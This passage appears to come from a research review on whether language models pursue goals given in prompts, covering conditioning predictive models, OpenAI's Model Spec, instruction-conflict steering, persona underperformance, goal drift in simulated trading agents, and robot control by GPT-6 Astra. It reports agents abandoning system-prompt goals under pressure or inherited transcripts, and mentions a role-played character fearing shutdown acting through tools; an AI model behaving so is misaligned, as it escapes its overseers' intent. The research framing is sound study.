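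The argument for neutrality rests on how pretraining works. The next word is already in the document, so the model's prediction cannot change it. Training therefore gives no advantage to predictions that would bring about one outcome rather than another, which means it doesn't directly select for a model with aims of its own. A network could still acquire such aims by accident and predict well.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call the thesis "basically right" and build a safety proposal on it. A user could show a powerful model the beginning of a researcher's project and let it predict what the researcher has written a year later, instead of giving the model a goal to pursue. To predict this well, the model has to infer what happened during the year. They also argue that a capable model cannot simply imitate one author at a time, because what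 people write depends on the world around them. On this view, all the characters a model can play draw on the same knowledge of the world.

A prompt can set which words appear but not whether they are true, which complicates the proposal and every other prompted goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to pictures from a camera. A user can ask what follows if the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but not what follows if the diamond is really there. Likewise, putting "New York Times" at the top of a prompt doesn't guarantee that the newspaper published the text, so the model has to estimate how likely that is. In the chess example, "a grandmaster is answering" helps only as far as such claims tend to be true in the training data.

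The model's inferences may also surprise the user. If the prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he wanted to be near his family. But if the model has information that he grew up there, it may infer that there was an earthquake. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned that a prompt could lead the model to predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without the user noticing.

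Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots in a similar way in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On their account, a chatbot plays a character that the prompt and the conversation define, and words like "wants" and "believes" apply to the character. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object, and at the end it names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. A model that first writes the object into private notes can stick to it. If goals work the same way, a vague prompt leaves several goals open, and the first words the model happens to produce narrow them down.

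Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot that is only playing a character who fears being switched off could still do real damage if it can send messages or use tools.

### Goals the data lack and preferences that training adds

The thesis allows any objective, but the coverage problem applies here too, because a predictor can imitate only agents that its training data make plausible. A model trained purely on medical textbooks will most likely respond to a request for a cure for Alzheimer's disease with what people have already written about curing it. A predictor prompted to act as an agent that cares only about making paper clips has to rely on thought experiments and fiction, because nobody has recorded a real one. The agent it imitates may therefore make the mistakes that the plot of such a story requires.

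The skill of the people who wrote the data does not strictly limit the model's skill, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that a document may list the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them correctly. Reinforcement learning relaxes the limit further because it can reward a correct answer that no author in the data would have written.

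The same later training also undermines the model's neutrality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If *π*<sub>0</sub> is the pretrained model, *r* is the reward for a reply and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

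If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves of the reply, then *λ* = 1 gives exactly the pretrained predictor conditioned on approval. A smaller *λ* gives the sharpened policy from the discussion of bandits, with *β* = 1/*λ*.

For a given prompt, the pretrained model might reply rudely 99% of the time and courteously 1% of the time. Raters might approve of 90% of the courteous replies and 60% of the rude ones.

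| Penalty *λ* | Probability of a courteous reply |
|---|---|
| No training | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% |

The prompt still determines the reply if the penalty is strong, but if it is weak, the model is courteous even though everything in the prompt points towards rudeness. The model then has, in effect, a standing preference for courtesy. Real training stops well before this optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the change but not its size.

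Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as another way of conditioning a predictor, but they are unsure whether that best describes the resulting models. The example suggests why the answer could depend on the penalty. The neutrality thesis seems a fair account of a model straight after pretraining. But the models people use have had much more training, and a prompt can only choose among the goals that this later training has left available.

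### Which instruction prevails

Developers choose some of these standing preferences, and OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue this goal on their own initiative. The models should instead follow a *chain of command*, which gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the one with more authority prevails.

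| Level | Typical content | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root and system | Hard rules, such as not helping to make a bomb | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | Instructions for a particular application | OpenAI's higher-level rules |
| User | Requests, and defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | For the defaults, a user who asks explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults for tone and style | Any sign that the user prefers something else |

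The model can make fun of a user who asks for it, because the request overrides the default against abuse, but nobody's request can override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. One rule, which requires controlling the side effects of an action, moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

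The new version also addresses the problem of the box in the top row. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model may follow an instruction too literally, but also that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should look for other evidence of what the person meant and, if that is not enough, ask. The robot could stop in the top-left corner and ask whether to try another route. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand a person's intentions. The model's goal may therefore come only partly from the current prompt.

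Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Both the defaults and the limits are in place before anyone types a goal. OpenAI intends the model to ignore certain commands, whereas the Lunar Lander agent that largely ignored its target return had a standing preference by accident.

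Models may not follow the chain of command as intended, because they have to learn it through training. No separate software sorts the instructions before the model reads them. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and gives several reasons why its models fall short of it. Training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec or teach something else by mistake, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also have learned to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in other situations.

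### How the ranking shows up inside a model

If training does produce a ranking, the network's internal activity should reflect it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for evidence of this using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a data format) and "answer in plain prose". They put one instruction in the *system prompt*, where developers give instructions, and the other in the user's message. A program then checked which one the reply followed.

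The eight models, all with publicly available weights, followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. To test whether an instruction's position mattered, the team also put both instructions into the user's message. Compared with this, putting an instruction in the system prompt made Google's Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it over the other, but made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, 29 points less likely to do so. Two models showed almost no effect, in one case because the model's input format has no separate place for a system prompt and the text becomes part of the user's message.

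The team then recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal signals just before it began its reply, and fitted a linear classifier to predict from them which instruction the model would follow. Its accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 97%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the wording and which instruction was in which place reached 80%, so the signals contain information that these features do not. Two other models gave similar results. The outcome is therefore largely settled before the first word of the reply, even in a model that nearly always follows the user's instruction.

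They could also change the outcome without altering the weights or the prompt. They fitted a separate classifier for each of four conflicts and averaged the directions in which the signals differed between the two outcomes. Adding this average to the signals in the network's twelfth layer raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, not counting garbled replies. The direction that separated the two outcomes most accurately raised the share to only 16% and caused refusals and repetition, so a signal that predicts the outcome evidently does not always control it.

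This experiment covered one small model and four conflicts, and the added signal had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. All the instructions were about things like format, tone and word choice, because a program can check those. It is still unknown whether a conflict between a user's goal and a safety rule leaves the same kind of trace.

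## How closely language-model agents follow the goals they are given

A program can check whether a reply has the right format, but the cause of a wrong result in a longer task is harder to identify. Suppose a user asks the nine-square robot for the battery and it brings coffee. The robot may lack the skill to reach the battery. It may have misunderstood the request, perhaps taking "battery" as a joke about needing energy. Or it may have understood the request and been able to reach the battery, but training left it with a stronger tendency to fetch coffee.

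These explanations predict different things. A robot without the skill will fail however the user words the request. A robot that misunderstood the request will describe the task incorrectly, but will succeed when the wording is clearer. A robot with a competing tendency can describe the right goal and has the skill to reach it, so it should improve if the user can give the instruction more weight. Few experiments make all of these comparisons, and the cause of a failure often remains partly unclear.

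### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A skill that works only in its usual setting is of little use for a new goal. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well. In one, the models had to add in base 9, where "10" means nine. The correct answer to 35 + 47 is then 83, but a model that uses ordinary arithmetic answers 82. Another task used a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a third, the models had to judge which chess openings are legal if the knights and bishops swap starting positions.

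These tasks change only the conditions, not the request or the reasoning it requires. To check whether a model had understood the new conditions, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to each task. In base 9, they asked which number comes next, so the right answer after 18 is 20. A model that answers 20 but gets the sums wrong has understood the new condition and has trouble applying it.

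The models, which included GPT-4 and a 2023 version of Claude, scored above chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently did substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar drop in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the problems contained rules that contradicted what the models had memorised, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The paper concludes, based partly on the models' written reasoning, that they recite memorised knowledge instead of applying the new rule, which would be a competing tendency. It calls this behaviour consistent, which seems too strong because both models still got more than a third of the problems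 right.

More recent models do better, at least when only the description of a task changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a game with numbers. The players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game as tic-tac-toe because the winning combinations are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of a square of numbers (2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; 4, 3, 8). A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The table shows how often each model made an optimal move against a perfect opponent.

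| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Disguised, with a total of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Two of the six models did worse than before, and the other four did at least as well. Remembered tic-tac-toe positions probably don't explain this. Only about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning summaries for the harder version mentioned tic-tac-toe, yet the model played almost perfectly. It may sometimes have recognised the game without naming it.

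Rada and Lisý also had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, play Connect Four. Each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random and lost all ten against a search program, after about ten moves on average. The wins show that the models understood the game's aim, so the losses suggest a lack of skill.

All of these disguises keep the same winning condition. Reversing it, so that three in a row loses, would better test whether a fixed model can use its knowledge for a new goal. The board and the legal moves would stay the same, but the best moves would change. If a model explained the reversed rule correctly but still completed its own rows, it would have a trained tendency to win. If it avoided obvious rows but lost to a good opponent, it would only lack practice at the reversed game.

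For games with unfamiliar rules, the results from 2023 are now a poor guide to the strongest models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game environments when the surrounding program let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a program that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Most of the shortfall in the first run therefore came from losing earlier reasoning rather than from a lack of skill, which a test with only one of these programs could not have shown.

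Models have more trouble with changed premises when there are no fixed rules for working out what follows. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended "what if" questions to six slightly older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable.

### Asking for wrong answers

A user can give a Decision Transformer a low target return. The closest equivalent for a language model is an instruction to do badly, which has practical uses. For example, students can learn by correcting the mistakes of a simulated classmate.

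In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer maths problems as a middle-school student who was either strong or weak at maths. A one-sentence instruction produced identical answers for both students, so the researchers wrote a detailed description of the weak student, who makes careless errors, misreads questions and counts on fingers. The prompt told the model to make realistic mistakes and label each one. The table shows accuracy on 100 word problems, averaged over three runs. For the last column, the models also checked whether their first answer suited the student, and then revised it.

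| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Claude's result after the review shows that it could produce wrong answers and understood that the persona called for them. Its higher score on the first attempt therefore seems to come from a competing tendency to answer correctly. Oddly, including a sample of a weak student's faulty work raised Claude's accuracy to 93.3%.

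The result for o1 is less clear. Its reasoning did change with the persona, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the contrast between the two students' reasoning 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. As the weak student, o1 wrote hesitant, self-doubting reasoning and then gave the right answer. But the prompt never stated how many answers should be wrong, and a weak student can struggle through an easy problem and get it right. A clearer test would ask for exactly four wrong answers out of ten and, separately, for a plausible wrong answer to a single problem. If o1 did the second but not the first, neither a vague goal nor an inability to make mistakes would explain the failure.

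All seven models are versions from 2024. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, ran a similar test on five models with publicly available weights, and they could also change how much weight the instruction had. They blame the failures on the helpful assistant manner that models learn after pretraining. For each new piece of text, their program runs the same model twice, once with the user's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two predictions:

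$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p_s(x)\left(\frac{p_s(x)}{p_d(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *p<sub>s</sub>* is the prediction with the user's system prompt and *p<sub>d</sub>* is the prediction with the default prompt. This is the sharpening formula from the discussion of bandits, with the default prompt replacing the behaviour policy and *β* = 1 + *α*.

Suppose the model must complete "9 + 9 + 9 =". With the default prompt, it gives 27 a probability of 98% and 26 a probability of 2%. The weak-student prompt changes these to 90% and 10%. The mistake is now five times as likely, but a program that always picks the most likely answer will still output 27. An *α* of 1 raises the probability of 26 to 38%, and an *α* of 2 raises it to 77%.

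| Model | Strong student, *α* = 0, 1, 2 | Weak student, *α* = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.0%, 89.5%, 83.0% | 88.0%, 46.5%, 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.5%, 90.0%, 75.5% | 91.0%, 31.5%, 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0%, 96.5%, 83.0% | 94.5%, 44.5%, 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5%, 75.5%, 65.5% | 43.0%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.0%, 88.0%, 81.5% | 19.0%, 13.0%, 10.5% |

The results for *α* = 1 are good evidence of a competing tendency. With the same weights and prompts, the Qwen models' weak students now made many mistakes while their strong students did about as well as before, so the models had evidently registered the instruction even without amplification. At *α* = 2 the strong students got worse too, so some of the weak students' additional mistakes probably came from general damage to the model's output. Olmo's weak student failed most of the problems without any amplification,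 so not every model resists the instruction.

Amplification had drawbacks in other tests as well. Dong and colleagues told the models to act as assistants for one subject and refuse everything else. With an *α* of 1, Llama 3.1 8B refused 61% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it accepted only 73% of the questions on its own subject, down from 99%. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell for all five models, although the paper describes it as stable. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each piece of text, which many commercial services do not fully provide.

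### Habits that prompts barely change

A user may want an agent to work differently, for instance by asking questions before it starts. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and classified their behaviour in 23 respects. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while the Qwen and Google models more often filled the gaps without telling the user. These habits were stable enough that, about 90% of the time, a model's profile from half of the tasks was closer to its own profile from the other half than to any other model's.

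They then prompted two of Google's models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, to adopt the behaviour that each model had shown least often in each respect. On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% for the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% for the smaller one, but the results varied widely around these averages.

| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B, before and after | Gemma 4 12B, before and after |
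|---|---|---|
| Use decorative symbols extensively | 16.5%, 98.4% | 3.2%, 96.5% |
| Search the web only after a first full answer | 4.3%, 37.2% | 4.7%, 28.3% |
| Cite sources throughout the answer | 4.1%, 6.6% | 3.2%, 8.5% |

Behaviours that were hard to change in one model were usually hard to change in the other (correlation 0.91). Further training on recordings of Claude Opus 5 did not bring the smaller Gemma model's profile any closer to Claude's.

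A trained habit is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Unlike adding symbols to a sentence, citing sources throughout requires finding them first, and the Gemma models searched the web less than some other models did. They may have failed to cite because they searched too little, or because they were poor at tracking where each claim came from. To test this, one could put suitable sources in the prompt and ask for the citations again. If the model still left them out, amplifying the instruction, as Dong and colleagues did, would show whether it had registered the request. This is possible because Gemma's weights are public.

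Asking the model itself would be a less reliable test. Song and colleagues gave 14 models a questionnaire about their habits. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour in only 51% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

### Holding to a goal through a long task

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it, which researchers call *goal drift*. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues studied this with a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the two goals require buying different stocks. The agent also receives messages that favour the other goal, such as a report of contaminated groundwater, and praise if it starts to give in. According to the summary in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), several models drifted, mainly because they continued the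 pattern of their earlier actions.

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, all from 2025. They measured drift by where the agent's money was at each step:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

*B*<sub>goal</sub> is the amount in stocks that serve the goal, *B*<sub>other</sub> is the amount in stocks that serve the other goal, and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Leaving that 20% uninvested instead still counts as drift, but only 0.1.

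Over 30 steps with the profit goal, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while every newer model showed little or no drift. The two reports are not exactly comparable, because Menon and colleagues used a more explicit system prompt and removed distracting requests from coworkers. However, GPT-4o-mini drifted under the new conditions too, so these changes alone don't explain why the newer models drifted so little.

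This resistance often disappeared when a model took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave another model the whole transcript and had it continue for ten steps with the same system prompt. In another test, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps of the model's own trading. In a third, a user message contradicted the system prompt without further pressure.

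| Test | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | Kept the goal | Kept the goal | Kept the goal |
| Taking over from a drifting agent | Returned to the goal | Adopted the drift | Adopted the drift |
| New goal in the system prompt | Switched | Kept the old goal | Switched |
| Contradictory user message | Always followed the system prompt | Mostly followed the system prompt | Mostly followed the user |

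An agent that follows the system prompt in one test may not do so in another. Qwen was better than most of the models at prioritizing the system prompt over the user's message, but it was among the easiest to divert from its goal with a transcript. Gemini immediately accepted a new goal from the system prompt but let a user's message override it.

Qwen and Gemini could evidently trade for profit, because they had done so for 30 steps on their own. Their inherited drift looks more like a competing tendency to continue the text in front of them than a lack of skill. A transcript full of environmental purchases suggests a trader who makes them, just as a history full of mistakes suggests a careless writer. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but not perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal after a takeover but did not pursue it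 effectively.

Some of the measured drift came from models misunderstanding the goal. In another version of the takeover, some models put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. GPT-5-mini drifted after a takeover when the prompt didn't explicitly require the agent to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. It consistently followed the goal when the prompt stated this requirement. The clearer wording made little difference to most of the other models, so ambiguity can't explain all of their drift.

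A further comparison could separate the effect of the transcript from the difficulty of repairing a bad portfolio. The new model would receive the same stocks and system prompt, but no record of the earlier decisions. If it sold the unsuitable stocks, the transcript would have caused the drift. If it kept them, it would either have misunderstood the instruction or lacked the skill to carry it out.

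Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure came from critically ill patients dying in the queue. Two of the newer models drifted under this pressure. After a takeover, however, most of the newer models returned to the goal more easily than in the trading task, even though a helpful assistant's trained values might be expected to cause more drift in the emergency room. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They treat these results as preliminary because they ran each condition only five times.

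### A general model as a robot controller

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control robot arms without further training. At each turn the model received three camera images, the positions of two robot arms and a description of the task. It replied with target positions for the grippers, which ordinary software turned into joint movements. The researchers ran 50 attempts at each of the 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot policies.

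Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more often than any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same software, so the software alone does not explain Astra's result. The comparison with the specialised policies is not quite equal, because they had not received the task descriptions. The study only rules out training for this evaluation, so OpenAI's own training may have included robot data.

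| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy overall (DM0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra was much better at working out what to do than at doing it precisely. In a game with tiles, the researchers saw it choose the tile that matched the opponent's play, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task, while one specialised policy succeeded 90% of the time. This suggests that Astra understood the goal but lacked the skill to achieve it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the failures may not reflect a lack of physical knowledge, because poor perception or an awkward interface could also cause them.

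*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) separates some of these causes in a larger set of experiments that varied Astra's inputs while keeping its weights fixed. On four difficult tasks, Astra succeeded 47.5% of the time with camera images alone and 67.5% when it also received an exact map of distances. Perception was therefore part of the problem, but about a third of the attempts failed even with exact distances.

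They then gave it different kinds of demonstration on five tasks, with 50 attempts per condition.

| Demonstration in the input | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last image | 46% |
| Series of images | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Series of images and recorded movements | 82% |
| Series of images, recorded movements and written steps | 86% |

In one task, Astra had to take a bowl out of a drawer and put it on a plate. Without a demonstration, it misunderstood the goal and picked up a different bowl from the top of the cabinet. With a series of images, it went for the right bowl but lacked the skill to reach it, and the cabinet blocked its arm. With written steps, it chose a workable approach and succeeded. In another task, Astra had to put a mug into a microwave. It kept trying to grasp the mug from above, and the microwave door blocked its arm until its input included recorded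 movements that used a different angle. It adapted these movements to the new scene instead of replaying them, so a fixed model can pick up some simple motor skills from its input.

Zhou and colleagues obtained their headline scores, 26.9% on RoboDojo and 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, with such demonstrations. They also built a set of tasks that have simple instructions but require exact angles and coordinated turning. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of these. Because the instructions left little to misunderstand, the low score again suggests that precise movement is the main weakness. On physical robots, also without demonstrations, Astra succeeded 40% of the time.

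The model's apparent skill also depends on how many corrections it can make. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) had Astra study the training demonstrations for each task and write itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. With this package and up to ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, though attempts took more than three hours on average. The additional steps roughly tripled its success, with the largest gains on precision tasks. Evidently, standard attempts often ended while the model was still correcting its mistakes. The format of the commands also affected success. In a separate comparison, Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it had to specify joint angles and 18.1% when it could specify a direction and a distance.

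Demonstrations do not always help. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, and its success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and positions, and to 12.9% with a written description of the movements. They suggest that the model may have copied positions that were right only in the example, which would resemble the trading agents' tendency to continue someone else's transcript. In the study with the self-written packages, demonstrations also helped less when the test tasks were less similar to the demonstrated ones, which is the coverage problem occurring in the model's input instead of its training data.

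Repeated correction is a poor strategy on a physical robot because a collision can end the attempt. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after Astra's movements damaged equipment. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports trials on eight kinds of robot, in which Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

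The same study placed Astra in a simulated apartment where requests described only what a person needed. While putting groceries away, it opened the refrigerator for the milk, turned to carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. When it cooked an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner but was too slow, because the simulation kept running while it reasoned and acted, and the egg burned. The refrigerator failure is harder to diagnose because nobody had told Astra to close the door. One could repeat the task with that instruction added. If Astra then closed the door, it had failed to infer a step that the original request left out. If it still left the door open, one could interrupt it and ask what remained to be done, to see whether it had lost track of the door or was ignoring it.

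## Whether world knowledge is stored separately from goals

A model that can put a mug into a microwave and put groceries away with the same weights has learned a lot about what actions do. It may store this knowledge in one place and use it for every goal, like the planner with the exchangeable reward. Or it may store many ready-made responses, each tied to the kind of request it was paired with in training. Both kinds of model can follow familiar commands equally well, but only a model with shared knowledge would use everything it has learned when given a new goal.

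### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* proves that if a policy does nearly as well as possible on enough multi-step goals, the policy alone determines the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in one state leads to another. The proof includes a method for calculating them by giving the agent goals and watching its first action, without access to its weights.

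Suppose the centre of the nine-square floor is slippery. Moving right from there takes the robot to the next square with probability 0.7, and otherwise it ends up somewhere else. We want to find this number by asking the robot, which starts in the bottom-left corner, to satisfy either one of two conditions:

- Move up first. Then try the slippery move ten times and succeed at most *k* times.
- Move right first. Then try the slippery move ten times and succeed more than *k* times.

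The robot has no time limit for returning to the centre between attempts. It cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so it can only pick the more likely condition, and its first move shows which one it has picked.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Up |
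| 8 | 85% | 15% | Up |

The robot switches at *k* = 7. Subtracting one half and dividing by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.65. Repeating this for every combination of square, move and next square produces a complete world model.

The theorem allows the robot to be imperfect. If its failure rate is *δ*, its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot in the example still has to switch at 7, because a 38% chance is less than nine tenths of 62%. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

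### How accurate the recovered model is

If *p* is the true transition probability and *p̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *n* is the *depth* of the goals, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. The opening move adds one sub-goal and each attempt at the slippery move adds two (making the move, then landing in the required square), so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21.

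For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals the probability to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate up to depth 901. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, however, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so a fairly competent agent may encode nothing about the event.

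The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state can be reached from every other, so the nine-square robot would have to carry on after reaching the coffee. The agent must observe the state fully, have at least two actions, and always respond to the same history and goal with the same action.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these conditions. Agents may now choose actions at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, but the guarantee is weaker. In the example with a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

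Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Suppose an optimal robot prefers three successes in a row to a single failure, but prefers a single failure to four successes in a row. These preferences are right if the success probability *p* is 0.7, since the chance of three successes is then 34%, of a single failure 30%, and of four successes 24%. They are right only if *p*³ is at least 1 − *p* and *p*⁴ is at most 1 − *p*, which puts *p* between 0.68 and 0.72. This range, found from two questions, is narrower than the one the ten-attempt method gave.

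Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that observe the state only partly, or not at all. Even a blind robot has to know its environment, because the goals refer to the real squares and there is no time limit. The robot can wander at random until it has made the required attempts, so it uses its knowledge only to choose the first move. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the floor. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow solutions were penalized.

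### Testing the extraction

*General agents contain world models* also tests a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
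| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that these estimates would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average. Increasing goal depth beyond 50 improved them little, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. This fits a variant of the theorem in the same paper, which shows that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to mistaken beliefs about the environment, the method recovers those beliefs.

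However, each of these agents learned an explicit world model and planned its actions with it, although the extraction method had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model that is known to be there, but not that a network trained without one, such as a Decision Transformer, acquires one.

### Goals that require little knowledge

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, such as "be in the centre after your next move". If all four moves on a floor have the same effects, every choice is optimal for every such goal, whatever the shared probabilities are. The same policy is therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition, so no method could narrow that value down from the policy.

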